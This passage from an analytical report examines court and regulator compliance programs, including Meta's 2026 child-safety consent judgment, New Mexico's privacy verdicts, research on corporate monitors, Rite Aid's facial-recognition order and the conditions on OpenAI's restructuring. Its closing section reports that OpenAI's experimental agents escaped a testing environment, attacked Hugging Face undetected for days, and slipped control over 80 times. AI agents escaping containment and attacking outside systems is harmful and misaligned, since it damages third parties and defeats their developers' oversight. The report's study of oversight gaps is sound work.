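Donato also had advice from a court-appointed economist. *Google, Epic Games abandon effort to modify US Play Store injunction* (Wilts, 2026) reports that the companies withdrew their request in July 2026 after the economist raised concerns about the proposed changes. Google confirmed that it would continue to comply with the original order, according to MLex's *Google, Epic withdraw bid to modify US Play Store injunction* (2026). Donato canceled the hearing on the proposed changes and scheduled a status conference, where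 he expected the companies to discuss Google's compliance.

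## The 2026 child-safety judgments against Meta

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who held Apple in contempt over its App Store, entered a consent judgment against Meta on 26 August 2026, settling a suit by 29 states over harm to children and teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. The 2020 order mostly governs how Meta makes and records privacy decisions, but the new judgment also dictates how some of its products must work.

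The states had sued in October 2023. They alleged that Meta designed its platforms to keep young people hooked, misled the public about the dangers, and collected data from children under 13 in violation of the federal children's online privacy law. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement.

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the case to trial on 18 August before an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge. They sought roughly $200 billion in penalties as well as changes to the platforms, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. The trial was expected to last about six weeks, but the two sides settled before its fifth day.

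In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states and Meta told the judge that they had negotiated for more than two years, with technical experts on both sides. She approved the settlement the day they filed it, whereas Judge Kelly took nine months to approve the 2019 settlement with the FTC. Her legal test was much like his, and under it a judge presumes that a settlement is valid if experienced lawyers negotiated it at arm's length.

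### What Meta pays

The law firm Hunton puts Meta's expected payment at about $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which uses the exhibits to the judgment, gives a maximum of $17.2 billion. The figure of about $18 billion in many headlines includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026) gives a minimum of about $12.7 billion. The difference from Hunton's $12.2 billion may be the $459 million that Meta agreed to pay over the states' remaining Cambridge Analytica claims.

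If the total were $12.2 billion, Meta would pay about $1.2 billion a year, roughly 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. That is a small fraction of what the four states wanted, but a plaintiff's demand is a poor guide to what a judge would award, as the Dish Network case showed.

Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if rival platforms accept comparable safety duties and make comparable payments. The Free Speech Center names YouTube and TikTok as the rivals, while Mondaq also includes Snapchat. According to the Free Speech Center, the rivals' safety features would have to include a one-hour daily limit, which is stricter than the two-hour limit Meta initially accepted.

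This condition gives the states a financial reason to pursue the other companies. Meta would have to pay more if the states succeeded, yet it has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who meet a restriction in one app move to another. This is a fair point about safety, but it is also a commercial problem for Meta, which would lose young users to any rival without a time limit.

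### What the products must do

Meta has six months from the date the agreement took effect, until about the end of February 2027, to make the product changes. During an initial five-year phase, teenagers in the participating states get these defaults, according to Hunton:

- a limit of two hours a day on Meta's platforms
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m.
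- no visible counts of likes and reactions

Only a parent can loosen the time limits. Meta must also silence notifications during school hours and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must tell parents how long their child spends on the platforms, whether the child has opened a second account, when the child first exchanges direct messages with an adult, and whether the child repeatedly searches for terms linked to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

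Teenagers can choose a non-personalized feed that shows their connections' posts in chronological order. The algorithmic feed remains the default, however, and according to Mondaq, Meta can keep design features such as infinite scroll. This is probably the largest gap in the product terms, because the states had argued that the design itself drives compulsive use, and most people never change a default setting. The judgment's time limits also depend on people keeping the default.

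The limits work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. Within a year of the effective date, Meta must have an age-assurance framework, a set of methods for estimating a user's age without relying on the birth date the user entered. It must build and test a model that identifies children under 13, remove their accounts, and report the results every year.

This duty is harder to enforce than a curfew. Suppose 10 million accounts are registered as belonging to teenagers, but 500,000 of them belong to younger children. A model that catches 80% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of the teenagers would remove 400,000 children and 475,000 teenagers. Meta could spare most of the teenagers by requiring stronger evidence before the model flags an account, but the model would then miss more children. A yearly count of removed accounts would not measure how many children remained, just as Meta's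 count of privacy reviews does not measure how many of them changed a product.

The curfew is much easier to check, because anyone with a teenager's account can open Instagram at half past midnight and see whether it works. A judge could therefore decide whether Meta had obeyed without defining a "reasonable" program, the problem that led a court to vacate the FTC's order against LabMD.

### The auditor

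Meta and a committee of the participating states jointly choose an independent auditor. The auditor evaluates whether Meta has made the changes, writes reports, and publishes executive summaries. If it finds a material gap in compliance, Meta prepares a corrective-action plan, which the auditor reviews. According to Mondaq (2026), the settlement also gives the auditor broad access to company information and lets it communicate directly with the attorneys general.

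Suppose a coding error lets some teenagers switch off the two-hour limit without a parent, much as errors in Messenger Kids let children chat with unapproved contacts. The auditor could find the error by testing sample accounts or reading bug reports it can request. It would report the gap, and Meta would have to plan a repair. The states could follow the repair through the auditor and go back to Gonzalez Rogers if Meta neglected it. Meta's privacy assessor can similarly report problems to the FTC, but has no duty to publish anything.

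The executive summary could state that Meta had complied in most respects but omit the number of accounts tested, the kind of detail that the FTC withheld from Protiviti's report. Its value to outsiders will depend on how much the auditor includes and how hard the states press for detail.

### The ban on misleading safety claims

A separate injunction bars Meta from misleading the public about its safety features. Consumer protection law already forbids companies to deceive people, but without the injunction an attorney general would have to bring a new case and prove a violation of the state's consumer law. The injunction lets the states enforce the judgment directly, as the shorter Mondaq article explains, and a breach could put Meta in contempt of court.

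At trial, the states confronted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, with his public statements promoting "Take a Break", a feature that reminds people to stop scrolling. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it. Statements of this kind, which were at issue in the case, may be literally true and still give parents a false impression if they omit how few people use the feature.

It is unclear how well the ban would handle this. If Meta announced that the curfew applied to every teenager while its own records showed that it missed a third of them, the states would have a strong case. A claim that Instagram is "built with safety in mind" would be much harder to challenge because it is probably too vague to support a finding of contempt. The injunction gives Meta a reason to keep its claims vague, although vague claims reassure fewer parents.

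### Side by side with the 2020 order

| | The 2020 order | The August 2026 judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the outside checker | Meta, with the FTC's approval | Meta and a committee of states, jointly |
| What the public sees | No required publication; redacted copies after records requests | Executive summaries of the auditor's reports |
| What Meta must do | Review risks and record decisions, with a few specific limits on data use | Build named features, with times and defaults |
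| Misleading statements | Banned on privacy | Banned on safety features |
| Who enforces | The FTC and the Justice Department | State attorneys general |
| Length | 20 years | 10 years |

The process for choosing the auditor is a modest improvement, because the states help make the selection instead of only approving or rejecting Meta's candidate. Neither arrangement goes as far as the Gujarat experiment, which assigned auditors at random.

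The more important difference is in what Meta must do. Rohit Chopra complained in 2019 that Facebook could write down the risks of a harmful feature and launch it anyway. Meta cannot satisfy the new judgment by documenting its reasons for letting 14-year-olds scroll at 3 a.m. But a rule that names features covers only those features. If Meta launched Running Partners, a hypothetical feature that matches runners, the 2020 order would require a review of its risks. The new judgment would cover the time teenagers spent on it inside Instagram, but the judgment's main product terms were not written to address the risk of a stranger learning a runner's route.

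The judgment also leaves in place much of what the FTC tried to change in 2023, when it proposed to stop Meta from profiting from minors' data. The privacy group EPIC, in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), welcomed the pressure that produced the deal but said that more was needed to address "abusive underlying data practices". The states obtained their judgment less than three years after suing, while the FTC's proposal, made five months before they sued, is still in court.

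### Will anyone measure whether children are better off?

Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher and whistleblower, called the settlement "a pretty big mixed bag" in a KNAU radio interview the day after it was announced, *Former Meta employee on company's settlement*. He said the states' case was about addiction and emotional well-being, so the only way to know whether the new tools help is to measure addiction, anxiety and worry over time. He saw nothing in the settlement that required Meta to do so.

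Sattizahn is not a neutral observer, since he had testified in a similar trial in Tennessee and was due to testify in Oakland. He also said that Meta had told researchers to avoid these measurements or to remove them from internal documents. If this is true, the company is less likely to volunteer them.

The states describe the auditor's job more broadly. The Minnesota Attorney General (2026) announced that the auditor and the states would regularly assess the "implementation and the efficacy" of the new features. The Oregon Department of Justice promised checks that the changes were "working as intended" (*AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*).

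These statements don't quite answer Sattizahn, because a feature can work as intended without helping anyone. An auditor could pass the curfew because Instagram closes at midnight, without checking whether a 15-year-old then sleeps, opens TikTok or logs in through an account registered to an adult. Sattizahn also warned that children have found it very easy to get around such limits. The evidence on "Take a Break" supports his general point, since almost no teenager used the feature. But defaults that only a parent can loosen should reach far more people than an optional reminder.

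Measuring how the limits affect teenagers' well-being would be difficult but possible. Meta could introduce them at different times for randomly chosen groups of teenagers and survey each group before and after. If it keeps its old settings in Florida, which did not join the settlement, researchers could compare teenagers there with those elsewhere, although other differences between the states would make the result less certain. The six-month deadline leaves little time to plan either study, and the more reliable randomized comparison will be impossible once every teenager has the limits.

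The states' main argument for settling is that it gets changes now. The Oregon Department of Justice called these changes more significant and comprehensive than any a court had previously ordered. In the joint motion, the states and Meta argued that the terms directly address the alleged violations. If the states had won at trial, they would still have had to persuade the judge to order a redesign of the products and then defend her decision on appeal. Epic's injunction against Apple, for example, took more than two years to take effect.

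It is too early to judge whether the deal protects children, as the states claim. The deadline for the product changes has not arrived, and Meta has until about the end of August 2027 to set up its age-assurance framework. Nobody yet knows how many teenagers the limits will reach, how strict the auditor will be, or whether the attorneys general will go back to court over a breach.

### New Mexico's separate case

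New Mexico did not join the child-safety settlement because it had already won at trial. Earlier in 2026, a jury there found that Meta had deceived consumers about the safety of its platforms and enabled child exploitation, and ordered it to pay $375 million. This was the first trial win by a state against a major technology company over harm to children, according to Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*. A judge later added $567 million for abatement, which, unlike a penalty, is meant to end a continuing harm to the public rather than punish past conduct. New Mexico's privacy judgment of October 2026 is a separate matter.

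The two awards total $942 million, or about $440 for each of New Mexico's roughly 2.1 million residents. Meta's minimum payment under the multistate judgment is about $40 per resident of the participating states, spread over ten years. The comparison favors going to trial, but no appeals court appears to have ruled on either award, and an appeal could reduce or overturn them.

Hunton and Mondaq describe New Mexico's remedy as monetary and mention no monitor. The state seems to have won far more money per person than the other states, but no equivalent of their auditor. Florida has said it will also go to trial. Thousands of individuals and school districts are still suing Meta. The August judgment gives them little direct help because, according to Hunton, it creates no private right to sue and sets no standard of care.

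## Whether company conduct changed

A mandated compliance program can change how much a company spends, how its employees work, and how it treats its users. In the Running Partners example, Meta could hire more reviewers who write a careful Privacy Review Statement while copies of the routes remain in another team's database. The FTC wants the program to protect the routes, but most of what Meta publishes is about the reviewers.

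### What Meta has spent

Meta reports that since 2019 it has spent more than $8 billion on privacy and expanded its privacy staff from a few dozen people in its product, engineering and operations teams to more than 3,000. In May 2023, it said the assessment then ending had taken more than 200,000 audit hours, equal to about 50 people working full time for two years.

These are all Meta's own claims. The company has not explained how much of the money went to work that European law would have required anyway, or how many of the audit hours the assessor worked. The $8 billion is only a little over 1% of its revenue from 2019 to 2024.

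Still, the growth in staff is too large and too close to the settlement to be a coincidence. By Meta's count, after more than six years under the 2012 order, only a few dozen people in those teams worked mainly on privacy. The 2020 order, or the scandal behind it, clearly led the company to spend more on privacy.

### How employees work

Outsiders can confirm only part of the change in Meta's procedures, because Protiviti's first assessment appears to be the only one published under the 2020 order.

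*Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner, 2025) cites a leaked Facebook memo, apparently the 2021 one about the advertising system. In it, Facebook engineers estimated that tracking personal data inside the company would take five years and hundreds of person-years of coding. Meta claimed in October 2025, more than four years later, to be mapping all its data flows. As a rough check, the estimate makes that claim at least plausible.

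Liao and colleagues also credit Facebook with deploying DELF, a tool that automates the deletion of users' data. They add that only a large company could have had the resources for the effort, and that such tools don't assure users that a company has deleted anything.

### Meta's conduct since April 2020

In June 2025, researchers from IMDEA Networks in Madrid, Radboud University and KU Leuven published a test of Meta's conduct. Many websites carry the Meta Pixel, code that reports visitors' actions to Meta for advertising. It recognizes a browser by a cookie, which users can delete or avoid by opening a private window.

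The researchers found that on Android phones the Pixel passed its cookie to the Facebook or Instagram app through a channel inside the phone. Because the user was logged in to the app, Meta could link the browsing to a named account, even if it took place in a private window. Meta began doing this in September 2024 and stopped around the time the researchers published. Meta said it had paused the feature while it discussed with Google a possible misunderstanding about Google's policies.

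The 2020 order requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before introducing a practice like this. Either the reviewers approved it or the team launched it without asking them, and both possibilities reflect badly on the program. The case closely resembles Google's bypassing of Safari's cookie blocking, which a graduate student discovered. We cannot tell from one case how common such practices are, and reviewers may have stopped others before launch without outsiders knowing.

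Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, sued Meta in September 2025 over conduct in the same period. He alleged that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could copy it without leaving a trace, and that hackers were taking over more than 100,000 accounts a day. In his view this broke the 2020 order, which tells the company to limit access to stored user data to employees with a business need. No court has tested his allegations.

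According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), Meta fired Baig in February 2025, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had reported the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Meta denied retaliating and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. It also said that his claims were distorted, that he had been an engineering manager with several layers of management above him, and that the federal agency that handles such complaints had rejected his.

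Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit without prejudice on 23 March 2026. Baig had relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), he had not alleged enough facts to show that he had reported either. Kim's *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (2026) adds that his reports about cybersecurity did not relate to internal accounting controls. The dismissal allows a corrected complaint, but none appears to have become public.

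The judge did not decide whether 1,500 engineers had the access that Baig described, so her ruling does not clear Meta. The ruling shows how little this law protects someone who reports a breach of an FTC order. An employee fired for reporting false financial accounts to the SEC can sue, but Baig would first have to recast his complaint about user data as one about securities. The FTC could check his main claim without his help by demanding the access records.

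### New Mexico's $25 billion judgment

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica and, unlike most other states, took the case to trial. On 25 September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that 26 of 29 public statements by the company and its executives were willfully deceptive. The statements concerned users' control over their information, the sale of data, the investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica, and the handling of hate speech and misinformation (Hunton, 2026).

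The size of the penalty depends on how many violations the jury counted. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) explains the count on the verdict form. For each of 11 statements in major news outlets, the jury counted 2.1 million violations, roughly one for every resident of the state. For each of 15 statements in Facebook's own channels, it counted 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users in 2020. The total was 43,899,720 violations.

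New Mexico law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, which would total $219.5 billion for Meta. Judge Francis Mathew found that the facts supported the maximum, but on 21 October he ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. That is about $569 per violation, roughly a hundred times the $5.56 per page view that Facebook paid in its 2019 settlement with the FTC.

Meta had asked for a cap of $3.45 billion and argued that the state had not proved that any consumer was misled, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). That objection is hard to dismiss because the jury counted infants and people who had never seen the statements. Meta says it will win on appeal. Its shares were up 2% just after the announcement, the Associated Press reported in *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026), so investors either expected worse or doubt that the company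 will ever pay the full amount.

Most of the privacy conduct at issue, including the Cambridge Analytica leak, predates April 2020. The evidence included a 2010 op-ed in which Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook would never sell users' information. IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case* reports that Facebook did not tell the public about the leak until 2018. It also quotes a message in which Zuckerberg suggested giving users a chance to change their privacy settings "but obviously don't encourage it". Some of the statements on hate speech and misinformation may be later, but they have little to do with the privacy program.

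KRWG's *Nearly a decade after the Cambridge Analytica scandal* (2026) reports that Facebook's lawyer, Dane Butswinkas, called the evidence at trial outdated and said that safeguards had improved. In closing, the defense added that the state had found only one other data breach in five years, according to KRWG's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026). The argument that the evidence is outdated is fair as far as the 2020 order is concerned, because the verdict provides almost no information about that order.

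The verdict is much better evidence about the 2012 order, because Facebook was already running a mandated privacy program when it promised in 2018 to investigate apps that had taken large amounts of data. A former employee testified that pressure to finish and executives' anger over the cost had weakened the investigation (Salvatore, 2026, *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*). The state's lawyer told jurors that Facebook had flagged more than 2,000 apps internally without alerting users or forcing the apps to delete data. The jury found that Facebook had misled the public about the investigation.

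European penalties also arrive years after the conduct they punish. Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Meta under EU privacy law, fined the company €265 million in November 2022 over the scraping of users' profiles, €91 million in September 2024 over passwords stored without encryption, and €251 million in December 2024 over a data breach. All three failures dated from 2019 or earlier. If the delays continue, Meta may not be penalized for its current conduct until the 2030s, so the absence of such penalties today is poor evidence that the company is behaving well.

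New Mexico's attorney general said after the verdict that the state might ask for an audit of how Meta manages user data, according to The Indian Express' *Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds*. An audit could have produced evidence of Meta's current practices, but press accounts of the October ruling describe only its monetary terms.

### Studies of orders and monitors

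Researchers have rarely measured what an FTC order does to the company that signs it. The clearest study concerns YouTube. In September 2019 its owner, Google, agreed to pay $170 million to settle FTC and New York claims that YouTube had collected children's data without parental consent. Google also agreed to make creators label videos aimed at children. In January 2020 YouTube stopped showing personalized ads on those videos.

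In *COPPAcalypse?* (2023), Johnson, Lin, Cooper and Zhong followed about 5,000 top American YouTube channels and compared those aimed at children with the rest. The children's channels went on to publish 13% less content, and their views fell by 22%. Their creators evidently lost money, which suggests that YouTube no longer sold personalized ads on their videos as it had before.

The study measured creators' output, however, not whether YouTube had stopped collecting children's data. In 2023 the research firm Adalytics reported signs of personalized ads on children's videos, and Google disputed the firm's methods. The settlement also left children with less to watch, an effect that no compliance report would have included.

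The record on repeat violations is worse. Google, Facebook and Twitter all came under FTC orders between March 2011 and August 2012 and later paid penalties over alleged violations of those orders, Google within a year, Facebook after seven years and Twitter after eleven. Myspace accepted a similar order in 2012 and appears never to have paid a penalty, but few people were using it by then, so the FTC had little reason to investigate.

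In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. That figure is a share of settlements, so it doesn't measure how many companies offend again.

Outside supervision seems to reduce violations while it lasts. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) compared companies whose settlements with the Justice Department required a monitor with companies whose settlements did not. Those with a monitor committed 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was there, but the difference disappeared after the monitor left.

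This result favors the 20-year term of the 2020 order over Bromwich's two years at Apple. But Justice Department monitors typically work on site and recommend changes that the company is expected to adopt, while an FTC assessor has a narrower job.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to keep it.

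Facebook in 2019 looked like the plants that did badly. It had already broken one order, and it signed the next while a federal lawsuit was pending. The FTC's small privacy staff could not watch it closely, although the outside assessor partly makes up for that.

### Are these programs only symbolic?

A company can set up everything an order requires without changing its conduct much. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at Berkeley, developed the best-known version of this argument from employment law, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). Civil rights statutes banned discrimination without saying what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and personnel offices, and their own specialists spread the idea that these amounted to compliance.

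*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analyzed a sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly treated the existence of compliance structures as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether the structures worked. Commissioner Ohlhausen's dissent in the LifeLock case followed similar reasoning.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec pointed out that American law often reduces a company's liability if it has a compliance program, although courts and regulators struggle to tell good programs from bad ones. A company therefore has reason to adopt the visible parts, such as codes of conduct and training, and skip the parts that would interfere with profitable work. On her account, society bears the cost of these programs and gets little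 deterrence in return.

Ari Waldman, also a law professor, applied the argument to privacy. For *Industry Unbound* (2021) he interviewed scores of people at technology companies, including engineers, lawyers and privacy staff. Many engineers thought of privacy as encryption, or as giving users a notice to accept. Teams often treated privacy assessments as forms to fill out to get a launch approved. Many privacy staff believed in their work, but their employers had narrowed what it meant, so they saw no conflict between protecting users and helping products launch.

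Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed privacy officers and other specialists in the United States, Germany, Spain, France and Britain, choosing corporate officers whose peers regarded them as leaders. The American officers said that FTC enforcement, together with state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, had raised their standing. Because nobody could say exactly what the FTC would next call unfair or deceptive, executives needed someone to anticipate it and gave that person money and access. Privacy staff tended to have less influence over the business where the law mainly demanded specific paperwork, as in Spain and France.

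Edelman argues that vague law lets companies define compliance to suit themselves, while Bamberger and Mulligan argue that it keeps executives nervous enough to listen to their privacy officer. Both can be true of the same company, since the chief executive may listen to the officer while product teams three levels down treat the privacy review as a form to fill in.

Waldman argues that this happened. In an earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he reported that the ambitious ideas of privacy that leading officers described to Bamberger and Mulligan had mostly not reached product designers. His interviews are better evidence on that point because he spoke to the designers. But neither book measured what happened to anyone's data, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Officers whom their peers admire are also likely to work at companies with better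 programs.

Employment law, unlike privacy law, has outcomes that can be counted. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined federal staffing reports from 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of when each had adopted its diversity measures. Training managers about bias, or evaluating them on diversity, did least to raise the share of women and Black people in management. Making particular people responsible for diversity, through a committee, dedicated staff or a plan with goals, brought the broadest gains. Some programs also worked better at employers with federal affirmative action duties.

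A structure that looks symbolic can therefore change results if someone is accountable for them. This supports the 2020 order's use of named officers more than its yearly training of all employees. However, the workplaces chose their own measures, and those that appointed responsible staff may have cared more from the start.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Only a handful of technology companies have operated under a program as detailed as Meta's, and no similar company without one offers a fair comparison. Regulators also choose companies after a scandal, and a company that has just had its worst year will usually do better in the next few even without an order.

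Other rules took effect at nearly the same time. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applied from May 2018 and California's privacy law from January 2020. Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people in April 2021. A California judgment of March 2026 requires Meta to pay $50 million and follow detailed rules on the information Facebook shares with app developers (PPC Land, 2026). If Meta's treatment of developers improves after this judgment, the cause could be either California's action or the FTC's.

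Researchers can separate a rule's effect from other causes when the rule reaches different places at different times. States passed data breach disclosure laws in different years, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared identity theft reports before and after each law. They found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. The 2020 order covers one company and took effect everywhere on one day, so this method does not work for it.

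Better detection also distorts counts of known errors. Suppose that before the order Facebook made 100 serious privacy errors a year and found 10, and that afterwards it made 60 a year and found 40. Users would be better off, yet known errors would have quadrupled. PwC reported far fewer weaknesses than Protiviti, but that does not mean Facebook protected its users better in 2017 than in 2021. Studies of monitors have the same problem, because a monitor may uncover violations that would otherwise go unrecorded.

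Assessments that measured the same things every two years would help show whether conduct changed, if the FTC published them. The agency could also collect its own figures by having staff pose as developers each year, register a fixed number of test apps, and request data that Facebook's rules bar apps from getting. The share of requests that succeeded could be compared from year to year and would not depend on how hard Meta had looked for its own mistakes.

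## Compliance duties already placed on AI developers

As of November 2026, no court or regulator appears to have put the developer of a leading AI model under a compliance program as complete as Meta's. Several have imposed or negotiated parts of one, and developers have voluntarily promised other parts.

### A testing program for facial recognition

The FTC's most detailed program for an AI system applied to Rite Aid, a drugstore chain. The FTC alleged that from 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The agency also alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on data security. The company settled in December 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations, and a federal judge signed the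 consent judgment two months later.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned facial recognition in Rite Aid's stores and on its websites for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had collected for its facial recognition system, along with any models or algorithms derived from them, and to swear that it had done so.

After the ban, Rite Aid could use facial recognition again only if it first set up a monitoring program. The same condition applied immediately to other security systems that analyze people's bodies or voices. The company had to name a qualified employee to run the program, assess each system in writing before using it and every year afterward, and send the results to its board. It also had to test each system under conditions close to those in its stores, measure how often it was wrong, and check whether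 the errors varied by race, sex, age or disability.

Error rates matter here because few customers are on a watch list. Suppose 1,000 people enter a store in a day and two are on the list. A system that spots both, but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, produces two correct alerts and about ten false ones. An employee who trusts the alerts would usually confront an innocent person. The order therefore also required training on automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine's answer.

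Rite Aid could not use a system unless it had scientific evidence that the results were likely to be accurate. It also had to stop using a system if it had reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm and it could not promptly remove the risk. Commissioner Chopra had complained that Facebook's 2020 order lacked firm limits of this kind.

The outside assessor examined Rite Aid's data security every two years, but the order did not require it to check the company's own tests of its biometric systems. Rite Aid also had to report data breaches affecting 500 or more people, but not false matches.

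The chief executive's yearly certification covered the whole order. The signer could rely on personal knowledge or on experts on whom the signer "reasonably relies". This standard is stricter than the one in the 2020 order, which lists documents that Zuckerberg is entitled to trust. The assessor's first report also had to come with a publishable redacted version, so that outsiders would not have to wait for the FTC to prepare one.

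These requirements were never really tested. Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it settled, and it closed its last 89 stores in the fall of 2025 after a second bankruptcy (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). The ban had more than three years left, so the company never got to test a new facial recognition system under the order.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

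OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was founded in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. Delaware's represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means everyone, and California's supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state. OpenAI then proposed a for-profit public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would control.

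The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, accepted OpenAI's restructuring plan in October 2025, subject to conditions. OpenAI negotiated these, as companies negotiate consent orders. The conditions are not set by statute, and no judge entered them as an order, so a breach would not be contempt of court.

The main safeguard is the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures and halt a release that would be allowed under the company's own risk thresholds.

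The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the for-profit company's board, but he can attend all its meetings as an observer and must receive the information its directors get. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule partly addresses Chopra's objection to the duties of Facebook's committee members.

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General's Office (2025) adds more detail:

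- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the for-profit's mission, a weakening of its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
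- The for-profit must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission.
- The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes.

The 21-day notice covers corporate changes, not safety incidents. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell the state when it loses control of a model, have an executive certify compliance, or hire a permanent outside assessor, and it sets no penalties. The state's main leverage is that it reserved all its rights and that its decision not to object depends on the information OpenAI supplied.

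Critics disagreed about how much the conditions would achieve. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board had dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, saw the directors' duty on safety and the committee's power to halt releases as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

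### OpenAI's 2026 incidents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, states that OpenAI did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has since admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

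The incident exposed a gap in the conditions, because the committee's clearest power is to stop a release and these agents did their damage during testing, before any release. The committee also oversees safety in model development, and the memorandum promises it an "effective approval right" over the for-profit's safety decisions, so it may have had grounds to step in earlier. There is no public evidence that it did. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri listed technical reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting misbehaving agents among the company's responses, but did not mention any action by the committee.

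The quarterly meetings do not seem to have given the state what it needed either. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. His complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Meta, by comparison, has 14 days to answer such demands from the FTC under Part XV of the 2020 order.

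Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in the court that the memorandum names for disputes, but neither of his claims depends on the memorandum. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit rests on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim that someone's conduct endangers the community. A year earlier, in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". In the complaint, he blames the attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

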